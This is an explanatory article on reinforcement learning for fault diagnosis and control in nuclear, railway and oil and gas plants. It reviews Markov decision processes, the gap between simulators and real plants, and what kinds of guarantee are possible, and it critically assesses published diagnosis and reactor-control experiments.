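# Reinforcement learning for fault diagnosis and control in nuclear, railway and oil and gas plants: what learned policies can and cannot guarantee

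## Plants, faults, procedures and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to score higher later. Researchers have tried the method on nuclear power plants, railways and oil and gas facilities, hoping it could find faults, advise operators in an emergency or run equipment directly. Most of that work has used software models of plants. Training usually produces a neural network, a large collection of numbers from which nobody can tell why the program chose an action, so it is hard to know how far to trust the program near a reactor or a high-pressure gas line.

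### Three tasks

Suppose a pipe in a reactor's cooling circuit starts to leak. Diagnosis means identifying the fault as a leak in that circuit rather than a stuck valve or a broken pressure sensor. Procedure selection means choosing the written instructions that operators should follow, and procedure updating means revising those instructions when they no longer fit the plant's condition. Control means operating the physical equipment, such as valves, pumps and control rods (which absorb neutrons to slow the reaction), or the brakes on a train.

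A wrong control action affects the plant directly, whereas a wrong diagnosis has no effect until someone acts on it. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), classifies AI systems by how much a failure would matter and how independently the system acts. Its most demanding category covers systems whose failure could seriously affect safety and whose output people may be unable to check in the time available. The example given is control and protection algorithms.

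*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) follows a scheme from American research on human error, in which control room operators notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, plan a response and then carry it out. The diagnosis software shows several candidate faults with a confidence level for each, the measurements behind them and the time left before an automatic shutdown. It stops before the planning step, and the operator decides which procedure to enter.

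### The layers of a plant

Most of the time a plant runs on ordinary control. *Possibilities of reinforcement learning for nuclear power plants* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual equipment, including programmable logic controllers, which are industrial computers that run fixed rules, and proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers. A PID controller corrects a valve or heater according to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. It typically looks after one variable in one subsystem. Gong and colleagues see an opportunity for reinforcement learning because they consider the response speed and overshoot of PID controllers often unsatisfactory in something as interconnected as a nuclear plant.

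Alarms and operators form the layer above ordinary control. When a measurement leaves its normal range, an alarm sounds and the operators turn to an abnormal operating procedure for a disturbance or an emergency operating procedure for an accident.

The protection system is separate from all of this. It monitors important measurements and, when one crosses a preset limit, automatically shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling. Trains have an equivalent that applies the brakes, and oil and gas plants have emergency shutdown systems. Engineers keep protection apart from control so that a single fault cannot disable both. The American design criteria for reactors, which CustomsMobile reproduces, include one titled "Separation of Protection and Control Systems". Even a separate system can have the same hidden software error in all its channels, so designers often add a backup of a different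 design, as a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains.

A learned program outside the protection system can still make that system act more often. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe a hypothetical AI system, not connected to anything safety-related, that studies a plant's turbine maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and some of those trips shut down the reactor, placing avoidable demands on the protection system.

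### Event-based and function-based procedures

There are two main ways to write an emergency procedure. An event-based procedure covers one kind of accident, such as a broken steam line, so operators have to identify the accident before they take corrective action. If they identify it correctly, the procedure gives them the response best suited to it.

The IAEA's guide to operating procedures describes the limitations of event-based procedures. Operators may meet an event for which they have neither training nor a procedure. The safety analysis covers a finite number of events, and most event-based procedures are written as if each will unfold in a predetermined way. The procedures are also not linked to one another, so operators have no predefined method for handling a steam line break during a loss of coolant.

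A function-based procedure is organized around critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the core or maintaining pressure in the cooling circuit. If one of these functions weakens, operators follow the procedure to restore it, whatever the cause. The American nuclear industry moved toward such procedures after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the NRC's *Task HF4* set an objective that operators could control an upset without first diagnosing the event that caused it. Symptom-based procedures attach actions to individual measurements, and state-based procedures combine all the measurements into one description of the plant. The IAEA's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985) treats all three types as very similar.

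This approach also has drawbacks, because the action that restores a function may not be the best one for the accident in progress. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, an American technical report from the years after Three Mile Island, adds that different accidents can produce similar symptoms, so operators who watch only a few functions may misread the situation and respond badly. Many plants therefore use both kinds of procedure. In one country that the IAEA described in 1985, operators worked through event-based procedures while a technical adviser watched the overall state of the plant and could order them to abandon those procedures.

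The value of an automatic diagnosis depends on whether the crew uses event-based or function-based procedures. A wrong diagnosis leads the crew to the wrong instructions if the procedures are event-based. If they are function-based, the crew may miss the best response, but the instructions for keeping the core cool do not depend on the diagnosis.

### Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical model of a decision problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a numerical reward R(s, a). A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. The environment and the agent in reinforcement learning are what control engineers call the plant and the controller, according to Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

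*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, which has a boiler, a heat store and two gas-fired units that produce heat and electricity. The state includes storage temperatures, heat demand and energy prices. Every 180 seconds the agent picks one of three settings for each of the four components, which makes 81 possible actions. The reward subtracts running costs and penalties for, among other things, wrong temperatures and frequent switching.

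"Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. State-based emergency procedures rest on much the same idea, since they prescribe actions based on the plant's current state, regardless of how it got there. Real plants satisfy the assumption only roughly. Even at the Darmstadt research site, which has unusually good instruments, three temperature sensors per store are too few to determine how much heat the store holds.

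The agent tries to maximise the discounted return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. By a rule of thumb from *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with γ = 1 − 1/T looks about T steps ahead. At 180 seconds a step, γ = 0.99 means 100 steps, or five hours. Electricity prices follow a daily cycle, which is 480 steps, so an agent needs a γ of about 0.998 to exploit them. Lademann and colleagues suspect that their agent ignored price swings partly because its discount factor was too low.

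The action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy, the action values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each one. The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states the action might lead to.

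In an invented example with γ = 0.9, a pump is vibrating. Switching to the spare gives a reward of −2 now and leads to a healthy state with a value of 20, so the value of switching is −2 + 0.9 × 20 = 16. Letting the pump run gives a reward of 1 now, with a 10% chance of a breakdown valued at −50 and a 90% chance of facing the same choice again, which has a value of 16. The value of letting it run is 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 16 − 0.1 × 50), or about 9.5, so the agent should switch.

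Diagnosis from recorded data fits this framework only loosely. The label the agent chooses does not affect the next recording, so the agent has no later consequences to plan for. This reduces the task to a simpler problem, the contextual bandit, which *Reinforcement Learning* discusses.

### How the agent learns

Solving the Bellman equation directly requires the transition probabilities, which nobody has for a real plant. Q-learning does not need them. After each step, it moves its stored estimate of Q(s, a) a little towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimated value in the next state.

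Deep Q-learning is one of three algorithms that recur in work on industrial plants. It replaces the table of values with a neural network, because a plant has far too many states to list. Gong and colleagues describe two techniques that keep it stable. The network trains on random samples of stored past experience, and a second copy of the network, updated only occasionally, supplies the targets.

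Proximal policy optimization adjusts the policy itself, making actions that turned out better than expected more probable. It clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability to a narrow band around 1. This prevents too large a change in one update (*Reinforced Graph of Thoughts*, 2026).

Soft actor-critic alternates between improving its estimates of Q and improving the policy that uses them. *Deep Inductive Logic Programming meets Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the quantity that the policy minimises as α log π(a | s) − Q(s, a), where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. The first term, weighted by α, penalises a policy for putting too much probability on one action, so the agent keeps trying alternatives.

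In their basic form, none of these algorithms has a way to rule out an action. They represent danger only as a low reward, so the agent will trade danger off against everything else in the reward.

### Training in a simulator

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, so it needs many attempts, including bad ones. Operators will not let a partly trained agent try dangerous actions on a real plant, such as draining a reactor's cooling circuit, and serious faults are too rare there to provide enough practice. Researchers therefore train the agent in a simulator, software that imitates the plant, and most also test it there.

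The simulator gap is the difference between how the simulator and the real plant behave. An agent can learn behavior that earns reward only in the simulator. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) describes transfer from simulation to the real world as a pervasive problem in applications from robots to traffic.

In simulation, a learned agent ran the Darmstadt heating network at a lower cost than the old rule-based controller, but it lost that advantage on the real network. The engineers had calibrated their simulator against measurements until it matched accumulated electricity and gas use over two days to within about 6%. Over 90 simulated days, the agent supplied energy at an operating cost of 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the rule-based controller. On the real network, the agent's cost was 8.6 cents and the rule-based controller's was 8.3. The agent's temperature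 shortfall also grew from 0.9 degrees in simulation to 3.5 on the real network, where the rule-based controller's was 1.1. The real trials lasted only three days and began from different storage temperatures, so the cost difference in those trials could well be noise. The loss of the simulated 18% saving is harder to attribute to noise, and it happened with a carefully built model of a fairly simple plant.

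### Why nobody can review a network line by line

Reviewers can check conventional control code against its requirements. If a relief valve is required to open above a certain pressure, a reviewer can find the line of code that opens it. Aviation formally requires this kind of check. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), under the software standard DO-178C, every requirement for the most critical software must be traceable to code and tests, and every piece of code must be traceable to a requirement. Code that cannot be traced to a requirement counts as a defect even if it works.

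No part of a trained network can be matched to the requirement. Its code is a short routine that multiplies and adds, and the routine is the same whatever the network's task. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which were set by training and not written by an engineer for a stated purpose. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* attributes the problem to the design process, which determines how such a system learns but not what it will learn. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, add that people tend to use networks where they cannot break the requirement down into small concrete steps.

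Zietsman also blames randomness, since some AI systems respond differently each time to the same input. This matters less for plant control. A policy that always takes its highest-valued action is repeatable, but its weights are no easier to match to a requirement.

Neural networks are also harder to test. Testers of ordinary software measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests run, but a single input runs through practically all of a network's code. Sun, Huang and colleagues therefore proposed other coverage measures in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that reactor operators can memorise conventional logic circuits and notice when one misbehaves, but cannot do this with a black box. In 2024 the three regulators knew of no method to quantify an AI component's failure probability, which is needed to assign a safety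 integrity level, the usual grade of reliability for a safety function.

### Four meanings of "guarantee"

With line-by-line review gone, researchers offer other kinds of assurance, and the word "guarantee" covers at least four of them.

The weakest guarantee is a good average in tests. It holds only for the conditions the testers chose and the simulator they used, and a policy with an excellent average can still fail disastrously on rare occasions. The Darmstadt agent, for example, had a good average over 90 simulated days.

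A more careful claim is a statistical bound, for example that, with 95% confidence, the policy fails in fewer than one run in a thousand. The bound holds only if the test runs are a fair and independent sample of the conditions in which the policy will later operate, and the policy stays unchanged after testing. If the runs took place in a simulator, the bound applies only to failures in the simulator.

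A mathematical proof can cover every case in a defined set, including cases that tests would miss. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish two forms. Step-wise verification shows that no input in a given range makes the policy choose an unsafe action. It needs no model of the plant, but somebody has to decide in advance which actions are unsafe in which situations, and a policy that passes at every step can still drift into danger as small errors add up. Multi-step verification follows the policy and plant together over time and can rule out this drift. However, the proof applies to a model of the plant, and most methods assume that the model is accurate. Marzari and colleagues list the mismatch between model and reality among the open problems.

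The remaining kind is a limit that other equipment enforces while the system runs. Protection systems do this, as do shields, which check each action the policy proposes and replace unsafe ones. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC see an advantage in this approach because, if conventional equipment keeps the AI's output within a safe range, people can trust that equipment instead of the network. The assurance depends on correct sensor readings, a correctly set limit, and a fallback that can return the plant to safety from any state the policy has put it in. It also covers only the limit itself. In Darmstadt, the old rule-based controller took over whenever the temperature in the middle of the buffer store left its permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), but the 3.5-degree shortfall in the heat supply still occurred.

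## Diagnosing faults from recorded data

A diagnosis program usually learns from recorded measurements, each labelled with the fault present at the time. The standard method is supervised learning. The program predicts a fault, and the training routine compares the prediction with the label and adjusts the program to make the right answer more probable. Some researchers use reinforcement learning instead. Each recording becomes a state, each fault name becomes an action, and the agent receives a reward when its chosen name matches the label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for X-rudder AUVs Fault Diagnosis* (2025), which deals with underwater vehicles, calls this set-up a "Troubleshooting Quiz Game".

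### From bearings to a nuclear test loop

The early work dealt with rotating machinery. In 2019, *Intelligent fault diagnosis for rotating machinery using deep Q-network* combined deep Q-learning with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal into a few informative numbers. In 2022, Qian and Liu applied deep reinforcement learning to rotating machinery in nuclear plants.

In 2024, researchers in China applied the approach to point machines, the motorised units that move railway switches. The Shenyang Railway Bureau's monitoring system records the motor current every 40 milliseconds, which gives about 145 readings for a normal movement of 5.8 seconds. The researchers used 630 recordings of one model, the ZDJ9, with 90 of normal movements and 90 of each of six faults, such as a jammed shaft or a relay that releases slightly late. They trained the agent on 504 recordings and kept the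 other 126 for testing. The agent received a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

The resulting deep Q-network mislabelled 2 of the 126 test recordings, an accuracy of 98.4%. Two earlier deep Q-network designs mislabelled 3 each. Among the supervised baselines, a convolutional network, which scans the signal for short patterns, made 4 errors, a recurrent network made 10 and a basic neural network made 15. The late relay fault was the hardest for the two weakest baselines because its current curve looks almost normal. The basic network recognised it in only 22% of cases.

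These figures are weak evidence for reinforcement learning itself. The best supervised baseline correctly diagnosed only two fewer recordings, although it was a smaller network with less training. It had one convolutional layer, 32 neurons in the next layer and a limit of 50 training iterations, whereas the deep Q-network had two convolutional layers, 128 neurons and 600 epochs of training. The researchers also ran the agent over the test set 100 times and reported that average accuracy rose to 99.2%, which they attributed to growing familiarity with the data. Repeated passes over the same 126 recordings are no better evidence of accuracy on new recordings than a single pass.

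Small datasets are a common problem in this field. The railway researchers had 72 training recordings per class, and they preferred deep Q-learning to proximal policy optimization partly because it can reuse stored samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for X-rudder AUVs Fault Diagnosis* adds dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising a small dataset. Its method reached 98.5% accuracy, higher than a support vector machine (an older classifier that draws a boundary between classes) or a basic neural network.

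In the most recent nuclear study, *Reinforcement Learning for Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Power Plant Operation and Maintenance*, Gursel, Madadi and colleagues (2026) looked for instrument and human errors in data from a test rig that pumps fluid around a loop. Their agent detects that something is wrong without having to choose from a long list of faults. They built in calorimetric equations, which relate heat, flow and temperature, so a reading that violates the heat balance is suspicious even if it looks ordinary by itself.

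They compared this agent with a reinforcement learning agent without the physics and with a support vector machine. One of their measures was the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of anomalies caught. The scores were 89.2% with the physics, 87.0% without it and 77.0% for the support vector machine. For every 100 anomalies caught, a score of 89.2% corresponds to roughly 24 false alarms and misses in total, and a score of 77.0% to about 60. Adding the physics therefore brought a modest gain. Neither baseline was a supervised neural network, so the larger gap to the support vector machine could come from reinforcement learning or from a more flexible model.

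On a test rig, researchers can know which readings are wrong. In an earlier project, *Using artificial intelligence to detect human errors in nuclear power plants*, Gursel, Khojandi and colleagues (2023) obtained 844 sets of hand-collected vibration readings from a feed pump at an American plant. The readings were not labelled as right or wrong, so the team had to evaluate its detector under assumed error rates of up to 10%. To get labelled data, it used a rig at the University of Tennessee, where people introduced errors on purpose. The detector did not use reinforcement learning, and neither did a study the team cites, in which other researchers used a variant of the support vector machine to look for anomalies in the petroleum industry's turbomachines.

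### Why most of these tasks are not sequential

In the Bellman equation, later consequences enter only through the second term, γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′). When an agent labels stored recordings, the next recording comes from the file whatever label the agent has just chosen. The probability P(s′ | s, a) is then the same for every action a, and so is the whole second term. Call it C(s), and the equation becomes

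Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + C(s)

Adding the same number to every option does not change which option is highest. The best policy therefore picks the label with the highest expected immediate reward, and the discount factor has no effect on the choice.

Let p(y | s) be the probability that the true fault is y given recording s, and r(a, y) the reward for answering a when the truth is y. The expected reward is

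R(s, a) = Σ p(y | s) r(a, y)

where the sum runs over all faults y. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, every term vanishes except the one where y equals a, which leaves R(s, a) = p(a | s). The best policy names the most probable fault. That is also the rule that maximises accuracy, and a supervised classifier approximates it. Rewards of +1 and −1 give 2p(a | s) − 1, which ranks the labels in the same order.

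*Variational Quantum Circuits in Offline Contextual Bandit Problems* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a related problem. In its simulated industrial process, the agent adjusts three control variables, while the setpoint, an external factor, stays fixed regardless of the agent's actions. Learning from a stored dataset then becomes supervised regression, in which a model predicts the reward from the setpoint and the control variables.

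A designer can make the label affect what happens next in training, for instance by ending the episode after a wrong answer, but this does not make the label affect the plant.

The reduction concerns the best possible policy, which can be harder to find when training by reward. Supervised learning provides the right label with every example, whereas an agent that guesses wrong among seven faults learns only that its guess was wrong, even though the researchers have the label. A high discount factor can also make training harder. If the recordings form one long episode and the reward is at most 1, then with γ = 0.99 the common term C(s) can approach 99, and the network has to detect a difference of 1 between right and wrong labels added to that term. The railway researchers set γ to 0.1, which keeps the common term below about 0.11.

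Çakır and Dumond (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Reinforcement Learning and Conventional Deep Learning Approaches*, made the comparison that the railway study lacks. They used supervised learning and reinforcement learning to train networks of the same size to sort vibration recordings of bearings into healthy, developing fault and faulty. On windows of raw signal, the supervised network reached 67.5% accuracy after about 6 minutes of training. A deep Q-network reached 33.1% after almost 11 hours, no better than guessing among three equally common classes. A revised version that made better use of its stored experience reached 62.6% in 26 minutes.

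When the researchers replaced the raw signal with a few statistics, such as its average and peak, the order reversed. The supervised network scored 70.0% after 2.5 seconds of training, and the deep Q-network scored 73.3% after 5 minutes. With a reward table tuned by trial and error, the deep Q-network scored 78.3%. All the accuracies in this second experiment are multiples of 1/60, which suggests a test set of about 60 samples. If so, the deep Q-network classified only two more samples correctly than the supervised network, or five more with the tuned reward table. With so few samples and a reward table tuned to this dataset, the reversal could easily be due to chance.

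### What a reward can still change

A reward function can penalize some mistakes more than others. Çakır and Dumond's tuned reward table gives +1 for any right answer. The penalty is 1.2 for confusing a developing fault with a full one, in either direction, because their earlier networks often made that mistake. The penalty is 1.0 for confusing a developing fault with a healthy bearing, and 0.5 for confusing a faulty bearing with a healthy one.

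Unequal rewards can change the best answer. Suppose that a recording has a 40% chance of showing a developing fault, a 30% chance of a full fault and a 30% chance of a healthy bearing. Under this table the expected rewards are:

- developing fault: 0.4 − 1.2 × 0.3 − 1.0 × 0.3 = −0.26
- faulty: −1.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.33
- healthy: −1.0 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 = −0.25

The agent should answer "healthy", although there is a 70% chance that the bearing is faulty. The penalty table raised accuracy on the dataset, but a maintenance engineer would be unlikely to choose it, because it gives a smaller penalty for calling a broken bearing healthy than for misjudging the severity of the damage.

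Çakır and Dumond note that supervised learning has a similar tool in class weights, which make errors on chosen classes count for more. They consider rewards more versatile because a reward can depend on the action as well as the true class. This is an advantage over class weights alone, but an engineer can get the same freedom without reinforcement learning by applying the same table to a supervised classifier's probabilities, as in the calculation above. Changing the table later does not require retraining the classifier.

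Reinforcement learning is better suited to the steps around classification than to classification itself. Çakır and Dumond cite earlier work in which an agent selects which parts of a vibration signal to keep, including one method designed for small samples. This selection can be sequential, because the value of one more feature depends on those already chosen. The search for a network design can also be sequential, with an agent choosing layers one after another and receiving the finished network's accuracy as its reward. The railway researchers instead compared four combinations of network and exploration strategy by hand.

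A reward can also score a whole series of outputs at once. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *A Fuzzy Reinforcement LSTM-based Longterm Prediction Model for Fault Conditions*, forecast how a simulated reactor's measurements would develop after a steam line break, up to 128 steps or about 21 minutes ahead. Because small errors accumulate over such a forecast, the model receives a delayed reward for the whole forecast, based on measures that experts helped to select. The model predicts how a fault will develop but does not identify the fault. The data covered only one type of accident, with 20 break sizes.

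### Choosing the next test

Diagnosis becomes sequential when the agent can gather more evidence before it answers. In active diagnosis, the agent can either run a test or name a fault, and each test changes what it knows before its next choice. The second term of the Bellman equation then differs between actions.

Suppose that a reactor's operators suspect a ruptured steam generator tube, which would let radioactive cooling water leak into the steam circuit. They put the probability of a rupture at 0.3. A test comes back positive with probability 0.9 if there is a rupture and 0.1 if there is not. After a positive result, Bayes' rule gives

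P(rupture | positive) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

After a negative result the probability falls to 0.03 / 0.66, or about 0.05.

Whether the test is worth doing depends on what the operators would do with the result and how much harm the delay would cause. Suppose, in invented units, that treating a rupture as something else causes a loss of 100, and carrying out the rupture procedure needlessly causes a loss of 20. With a 0.3 probability of a rupture and no test, the expected loss is 0.7 × 20 = 14 from starting the rupture procedure and 0.3 × 100 = 30 from ignoring the possibility of a rupture, so the operators should start the procedure.

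With the test, they follow that procedure only after a positive result. They then run it needlessly with probability 0.07 and miss a rupture with probability 0.03, so the expected loss is 0.07 × 20 + 0.03 × 100 = 4.4. The test therefore reduces the expected loss by 9.6. If it takes five minutes, they should test first when each minute of delay adds a loss of 1, but act at once when each minute adds 2, because the delay then adds 10.

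After a positive first result, a second test of the same quality has no value, even if it is instant, because no outcome could change what the operators do. A negative second result would bring the probability back to 0.3, where the rupture procedure is still the better choice. After a negative first result, a second test would save about 2.2. All this assumes that the two tests err independently, which would not be true of two readings from the same faulty sensor.

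The general rule compares stopping with continuing. If b is the current set of probabilities, the lowest achievable cost is

V(b) = min { cost of the best response now, cost of delay + expected V(b after the test) }

With several tests and dozens of possible faults, calculating exactly which test to run next soon becomes impractical, which makes learning a policy by trial and error attractive. The learned policy would also have to determine when to stop testing. It may not need to identify the fault if it can restore the plant without doing so.

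*OntoAct* (2026) introduces a test of active diagnosis called Tacit-FLE, set in a simulated factory with one hidden fault. The agent starts with the position and operating readings of each unit, as well as synthetic maintenance logs from past incidents. It can inspect a unit, wait, replace a part or refill a store. Production continues in the meantime, and a failed repair uses up one of a fixed number of turns, so a poor choice has consequences even if the agent eventually finds the fault.

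*Agentic4PDM* (2026) applies active investigation to bearing and motor faults. For each sample, an agent chooses what to examine next, while a separate program with fixed rules limits how much each finding can count towards the diagnosis, so the agent cannot give a weak finding arbitrary weight. The system had the best average macro-F1 over three datasets and the best result on a test set from an industrial customer. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual classes, so a rare fault counts as much as a common one. The system works without training, so active diagnosis does not depend on reinforcement learning.

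### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Nearly all the figures reported in this field are accuracies, or similar measures, on recordings that the researchers set aside before training. If the researchers chose them at random, these recordings contain the same kinds of fault from the same machines as the training data. The railway researchers expect their method to extend to other models of point machine, but their results come only from the ZDJ9.

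A fault type absent from the data is a harder problem. The railway agent can choose only from seven labels, so it would give a new type of fault one of those labels, possibly "normal". The test set contains no new fault types, so it cannot be used to measure how often this would happen. Operators who use event-based procedures would then open instructions for the wrong event.

One precaution is a separate check for unfamiliar data. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) tests such a check on a network that imitates a slow accident simulation. Across 1,100 test scenarios, the network's errors tended to be larger the further a scenario lay from the training data, so this distance can flag cases that need the full simulation. A diagnosis program could similarly report "unknown" when a recording lies too far from its training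 data. This would catch only new faults whose data look unusual, and could miss a fault like the late relay in the point machines, where the current is almost normal.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a program's confidence is justified. A program is calibrated if, among the cases where it reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Accuracy depends only on which answer the program ranks first, so a program can be 98% accurate and still be badly overconfident when it is wrong. The values in a deep Q-network estimate the probability of each fault if the rewards are 1 and 0 and γ = 0, but a higher γ adds the common term, and unequal rewards make the values depend on the sizes of the rewards as well as the probabilities.

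Even fault probabilities that are accurate on the dataset will be too high if faults are much rarer in service than in the dataset. Suppose a program catches 98% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of normal movements. In the railway test set, where six recordings in seven show a fault, almost every alarm would be genuine. If only one movement in 1,000 is faulty, the program would raise about 20 false alarms for every genuine one. Engineers can correct the probabilities with Bayes' rule if the program is calibrated and they know how common each fault is in service.

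A missed fault usually does far more harm than a false alarm. Sanami and Aghdam (2025), in *Calibrated Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time-series using Reinforcement Learning*, observe that detectors with few examples of anomalies often miss them, classifying them as normal.

An average success rate can hide weaker results on some types of fault. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Distribution-Grid Protection* (2026) trains an agent on stored data to disconnect the right line after a power grid fault. The agent's first disconnection was correct in 210 of 214 fault cases (98%). It was correct for all 193 ordinary short circuits, but for only 11 of 13 high-impedance faults, where little current flows and the fault is hard to detect, and 6 of 8 incipient faults, which are still developing. With only eight cases, the true success rate for incipient faults could plausibly be anywhere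 from about 35% to 97%.

After seeing the first results, the researchers tried a variant with a different discount factor, which was correct in 211 cases. It correctly diagnosed two more high-impedance faults but one fewer short circuit, a net gain of one case. Before preferring it, a utility would want to know the consequences of misdiagnosing each of those three faults.

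## Nuclear simulator experiments

Control is a sequential problem that suits reinforcement learning, because opening a valve changes what the controller measures next, whereas labelling a stored recording does not. Most studies of AI in nuclear plants rely on simulators, as *Robust AI for Accident Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants Using Meta-Learning* notes.

Neural-network control of reactors dates to at least the 1990s. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) notes that several studies report that reinforcement learning controllers track power changes better than PID controllers with fixed settings. The results of individual experiments are more mixed.

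### Start-up in the Korean simulator

South Korean researchers began with planned operations that crews still carry out largely by hand. They used the compact nuclear simulator, a simplified model of a Westinghouse pressurized water reactor of about 1,000 megawatts. High pressure keeps the reactor's water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer maintains that pressure with a cushion of steam, which heaters enlarge and a cold spray shrinks.

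Before a cold start-up, a reactor's pressurizer tank is full of water and has no steam cushion. In *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and PID Controllers for Automatic Cold Shutdown Operation*, Lee, Koo and colleagues (2022) trained soft actor-critic controllers to create one. The controllers had to hold the pressure near 27 kg/cm² while the tank heated up, then lower its water level to 50%. They operated the valves that add, drain and spray water, and their reward depended on the distance from the targets. The researchers also built PID controllers for the same valves, with one version tuned by the Ziegler–Nichols rule, a standard method from 1942, and another by reinforcement learning.

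| | PID, standard settings | Learned controllers | PID, learned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pressure error (kg/cm²) | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Time to reach target pressure (minutes) | 32 | 10 | 10 |
| Average level error (percentage points) | 9.6 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| Delay in reaching target level (minutes) | 144 | 93 | 38 |

PID controllers with learned settings did best overall, followed by fully learned controllers and then PID controllers with standard settings. This is useful for safety because a PID controller has only three settings per valve and engineers can still analyse it with established methods. However, the fully learned controllers moved the valves less often. Daeil Lee (2023), whose doctoral thesis *Development of Autonomous Operation Algorithm using Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes the same comparison, expects this to slow ageing and make failures less likely.

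The thesis also covers raising the reactor's power from 2% to 100%. If-then rules started the pumps and connected the generator, while a learned agent adjusted the control rods and the concentration of boron, a neutron absorber dissolved in the cooling water. The reward was the average of two scores, one for power and one for temperature, and each score was highest when its quantity was in the middle of the permitted band. The agent trained for 8,800 episodes (complete simulated runs) on up to 60 copies of the simulator at once. The combined system raised power at the intended 3% an hour and closely followed the established operating strategy. Lee did not compare it with a conventional controller on this task.

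Bae, Kim and Lee (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning for a multi-objective operation in a nuclear power plant*, gave one agent several goals. After the steam cushion has formed, operators heat the cooling water to about 176 °C while adjusting its pressure and volume. The goals interact because letting water out lowers both the pressure and the level. The agent set four valves and a heater once a minute. It received 10 points for each of the three measurements within a narrow band around its target, and 0.1 for keeping the run going. If it broke an operating limit, it lost 10 points and the run ended.

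Such a reward is hard to learn from because an agent that starts with random actions almost never reaches the target temperature. Bae and colleagues therefore added hindsight experience replay. If the agent aims for 170 °C but reaches 130 °C, the program stores some of its steps again as though 130 °C had been the target, which gives the agent an example of success to learn from. In earlier trials without this technique, the agent learned to control pressure and level but never temperature. With it, the agent learned to control pressure and level after about 400 episodes and temperature after about 4,200.

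The trained agent also cooled the water on request, although it had only practised heating. In training, 24 of the last 194 episodes (12%) ended because the agent broke an operating limit. Bae and colleagues attribute this to how rarely it received negative feedback. Those episodes added about 71,400 rewarded steps to the agent's stored experience and only 24 penalized ones. The penalty was also only a third of what the agent earned in one minute with all three targets met, so most of the deterrent came from losing future rewards. The agent chose actions partly at random during training. It would probably break limits less often with the randomness switched off, as it was in the later demonstration, but the paper gives no rate for that case.

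### Following demand in a microreactor

The most detailed comparison with a PID controller concerns load-following, in which a reactor adjusts its power to match demand. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) models the Holos-Quad, a 22-megawatt design that fits in a shipping container. It has eight rotating drums, each with neutron-absorbing material on one side. Turning that side towards the core lowers the power.

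At each one-second step, the agent chose a speed for the drums and received a reward of

r = 2 − |p − p*|

where p is the power and p* the demand, both in percent of full power. The researchers trained it by proximal policy optimization for up to 2 million steps, always on the same 200-second demand curve, and tuned the PID controller on that curve too.

On a new 200-second power curve, the agent's average error was 0.15% of full power and the PID controller's was 0.37%. On a curve that went down to lower power than in training, the agent's error was 0.23% and the PID controller's was 0.60%. But over five and a half hours, the agent's average error was 0.26%, about 40 times the PID controller's 0.0064%. Over such periods, the build-up and decay of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, slowly changes the reactor's response. The agent's training runs were too short to include this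 effect. A PID controller keeps turning the drums as long as an error remains, but the network's structure does not require the agent to do so.

Tunkle and colleagues consider an error below 1% acceptable. The PID controller had the largest momentary error on the long curve. They also note that a PID controller is only a reference point. A controller that plans ahead with a model of the reactor would probably do better, but a detailed model may make it too slow for real-time use.

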